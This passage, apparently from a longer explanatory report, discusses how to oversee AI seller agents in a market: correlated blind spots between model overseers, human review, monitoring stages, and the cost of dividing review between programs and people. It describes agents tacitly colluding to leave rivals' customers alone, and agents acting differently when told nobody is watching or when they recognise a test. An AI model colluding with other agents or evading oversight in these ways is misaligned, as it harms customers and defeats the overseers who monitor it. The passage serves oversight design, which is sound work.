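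Adding a second automated overseer helps less when it shares the first one's blind spots. In a comparison of more than 350 language models, also cited there, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each of two overseers misses 10% of breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of breaches get past both. If the second overseer instead misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both. The operator could reduce the overlap by choosing an overseer from a developer that none of the forty sellers uses, but models from different developers still share much of their training data. A program with fixed formulas avoids this problem, but it can check only what its designer decided to measure.

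People make different mistakes from models, so human review is useful even though it is slow. An employee who reads forty logs may miss a statistical pattern that a program would find immediately, but someone who knows the business might ask why no customer has changed sellers in a month. A program would check for that only if somebody had already thought of the question.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists three ways to check agents, which are audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. An audit would not have caught the forty sellers, because they learned to leave one another's customers alone only after they began trading. Overseers therefore have to rely mostly on monitoring during use. The institute has also examined how well today's oversight would work on more capable systems,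 and what could weaken it.

The operator can test for one form of evasion by giving an agent the same task several times, changing only what its instructions say about supervision. An agent needs closer monitoring if it competes for rivals' customers when told that it is under evaluation but leaves them alone when told that nobody is watching. But an agent that behaves the same way each time may have recognised every run as a test.

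Dividing the work between programs and people avoids some of these limits. A program with fixed formulas could check every round and impose measures that are easy to reverse, such as sending some orders to other sellers. People would decide on lasting penalties, such as the loss of a deposit. If all forty agents colluded throughout and the program flagged a fifth of the five-round periods, people would have 480 cases to decide. At half an hour each, these would take 240 hours, while reviewing every seller in every round at the same pace would take 6,000. Four reviewers could decide all 480 cases during trading if each round lasted an hour. If rounds lasted a minute, the reviews would continue after trading ended, and the operator would have to hold back part of the sellers' payments until they were finished.
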